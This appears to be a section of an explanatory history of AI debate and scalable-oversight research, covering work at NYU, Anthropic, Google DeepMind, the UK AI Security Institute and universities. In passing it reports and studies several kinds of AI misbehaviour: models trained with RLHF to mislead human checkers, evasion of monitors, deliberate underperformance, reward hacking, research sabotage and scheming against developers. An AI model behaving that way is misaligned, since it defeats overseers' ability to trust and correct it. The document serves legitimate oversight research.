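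In a 2024 talk, Michael described NYU's 2023 experiment as the first to use consultancy as a baseline for measuring progress on debate. Khan's team, Google DeepMind and the researchers who studied claims about COVID-19 later adopted it. Michael also pointed out that the model judge in Khan's study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy may have looked worse there than it would have with a more sceptical judge. The NYU team trained its next judge partly to fix this problem.

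Anthropic dropped NYU's limit on the length of quotations, but its debaters did not quote noticeably more as training went on. Its program marked a quotation as unverified even if the error was accidental, whereas Khan's was less strict. Anthropic described its trial as based on the agenda it had developed with NYU, so the quotation rules probably share an origin, though the idea is simple enough that two teams could have thought of it separately.

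People and transcripts also moved back to NYU. Khan's study supplied the judges for NYU's 2024 pilots on computer code, and some of the transcripts that Arnesen's team used to train its models. The small university group could not easily have gathered these experienced judges and thousands of speeches alone. In an account of their project, Arnesen, Rein and Michael explained that they were using openly available models and code so that people outside the major laboratories could continue the work.

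Michael has since tried to extend sandwiching to a different problem. In his 2024 talk, he rejected some people's argument that a method for getting true answers would solve alignment because a developer could simply ask the model what it ought to do. A person's instructions may not express what they want, and they might want something different after more thought. An overseer who checks only whether the model followed the instructions will miss both differences.

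Michael proposed an experiment called specification sandwiching. A person begins with a naive idea of what they want and writes instructions for an AI system. A second system then helps them reflect and revise the instructions. The process succeeds if the person later agrees that the first version was mistaken. Michael acknowledged that a manipulated person might also agree, and that researchers would need a way to recognise manipulation.

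### What Anthropic did after 2023

Anthropic's researchers remained involved in debate at least into 2024. Bowman, Perez and Ansh Radhakrishnan, who had run the Claude 2 trial, co-wrote Khan's paper, which used human judges. Bowman, Perez and Khan also co-wrote *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In that study, people had a few minutes to check a model's answers, including some to QuALITY questions. RLHF made the model better at convincing them without making it better at the task. This danger had motivated the debate experiments. The study measured it with real judges and ordinary training, but did not offer debate as a remedy.

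Anthropic's later work on oversight has taken other directions. Jan Leike, who moved there from OpenAI in 2024, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that its scalable oversight research had concentrated for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult tasks without a clear-cut way to check the result. The team had made little progress and did not really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning. Leike described the research effort as a whole, so his account doesn't show how much of it involved debate or how well debate worked.

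If that guess is right, sandwiching faces a difficulty too. An oversight method can help only if the supervisor has something to reason about, and experimenters need trustworthy answers to score it. QuALITY offered both because a careful reader could settle most questions from the text. Experimenters have no comparable set of answers for judging whether a research plan is good or a policy recommendation is sound.

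Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes using the company's own language models to do some of the research on scalable oversight. In another project, Claude trained other models to do better on benchmarks covering ten kinds of alignment failure, and found fixes that worked for all ten. Anthropic cautioned that such benchmarks only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

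Recent work on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes a benchmark of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors, and a method for testing defences against models that deliberately underperform on fuzzy tasks such as alignment research. Bowman's interests have moved in a similar direction. According to MATS's *Sam Bowman*, he leads a group working on alignment and AI welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation.

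The newer experiments have something in common with the debate research, since monitors, like judges, have to assess work that may be designed to fool them. The 2023 update had proposed testing whether debate could withstand models that were already scheming against their developers, an idea from Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. The newer experiments test other safeguards in a similar way. But these similarities are weak evidence that the newer experiments grew out of the NYU research, and many researchers with no connection to NYU were working on the same threat.

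The claim that Anthropic continued the programme is therefore well supported for 2022 to 2024 but doubtful afterwards. Anthropic still works on the problem the debates were meant to address, but the typical NYU experiment, in which a person questions two experts and must choose between them, is not prominent in its later work. Disappointing results, better models and staff changes could each explain the shift, though a company's publications do not show everything it tries internally.

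### Debate at other institutions

In his 2024 talk, Michael predicted that debate would need the kind of investment that developers already made in RLHF, including a lot of human feedback. He thought well-resourced organisations might be best placed to provide it. Among the big AI companies, Google DeepMind has published the most direct follow-up. Its 2024 work with model judges led to the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic helped prevent reward hacking in mathematics.

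Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will eventually provide accurate supervision for fuzzy tasks, the kind on which Leike reported little progress. Their success in mathematics does not show whether a critic would help where Anthropic got stuck.

The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on what debate would have to achieve before anyone could rely on it. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, became its chief scientist. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs depends on four claims:

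1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate some mistakes.

The human experiments bear mainly on the second claim and support only part of it. They show that judges often choose the honest side on certain questions, but the claim is about what a model learns from being judged. For the claim to hold, training must also explore enough strategies, since a model might otherwise never discover a successful lie or the reply that exposes it. Michael and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023. They warned against using only debaters already trained to be honest, because more capable systems might later find deceptive strategies that honest debaters had never practised answering.

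The fourth claim limits what debate could be used for. Anthropic's researchers had similarly said in 2023 that they saw debate mainly as a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance matters more than any single error. A judge who is right nine times in ten might be good enough to improve a research assistant through repeated feedback, but would be a poor safeguard against one catastrophic action. Buhl and colleagues presented their argument as a sketch and identified the research still needed to make it convincing.

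University researchers have taken up other parts of the work. For *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou at Harvard trained language models in prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. In this format, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but found that the incentives could still go wrong in practice. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University address the shortage of suitable human feedback. They argue that asking people to rate single responses can reward surface presentation, and they propose data designed for judging debates.

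Small independent teams have also continued this work. Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research, who wrote *When does debate help a weak judge?* with Naman Goyal, thanked Michael for his advice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded them and had also supported the NYU debates.

In their 2023 plan at NYU, Michael and colleagues wanted people to keep correcting the model judge as the debaters improved and moved into new subjects, so that the debaters could not settle into exploiting its mistakes. This step remains largely untried. Arnesen's team used human verdicts only once, before its debaters began training. Collecting them continuously would take much more work than the 2023 study, which took nearly a year from its first pilots to its final results.
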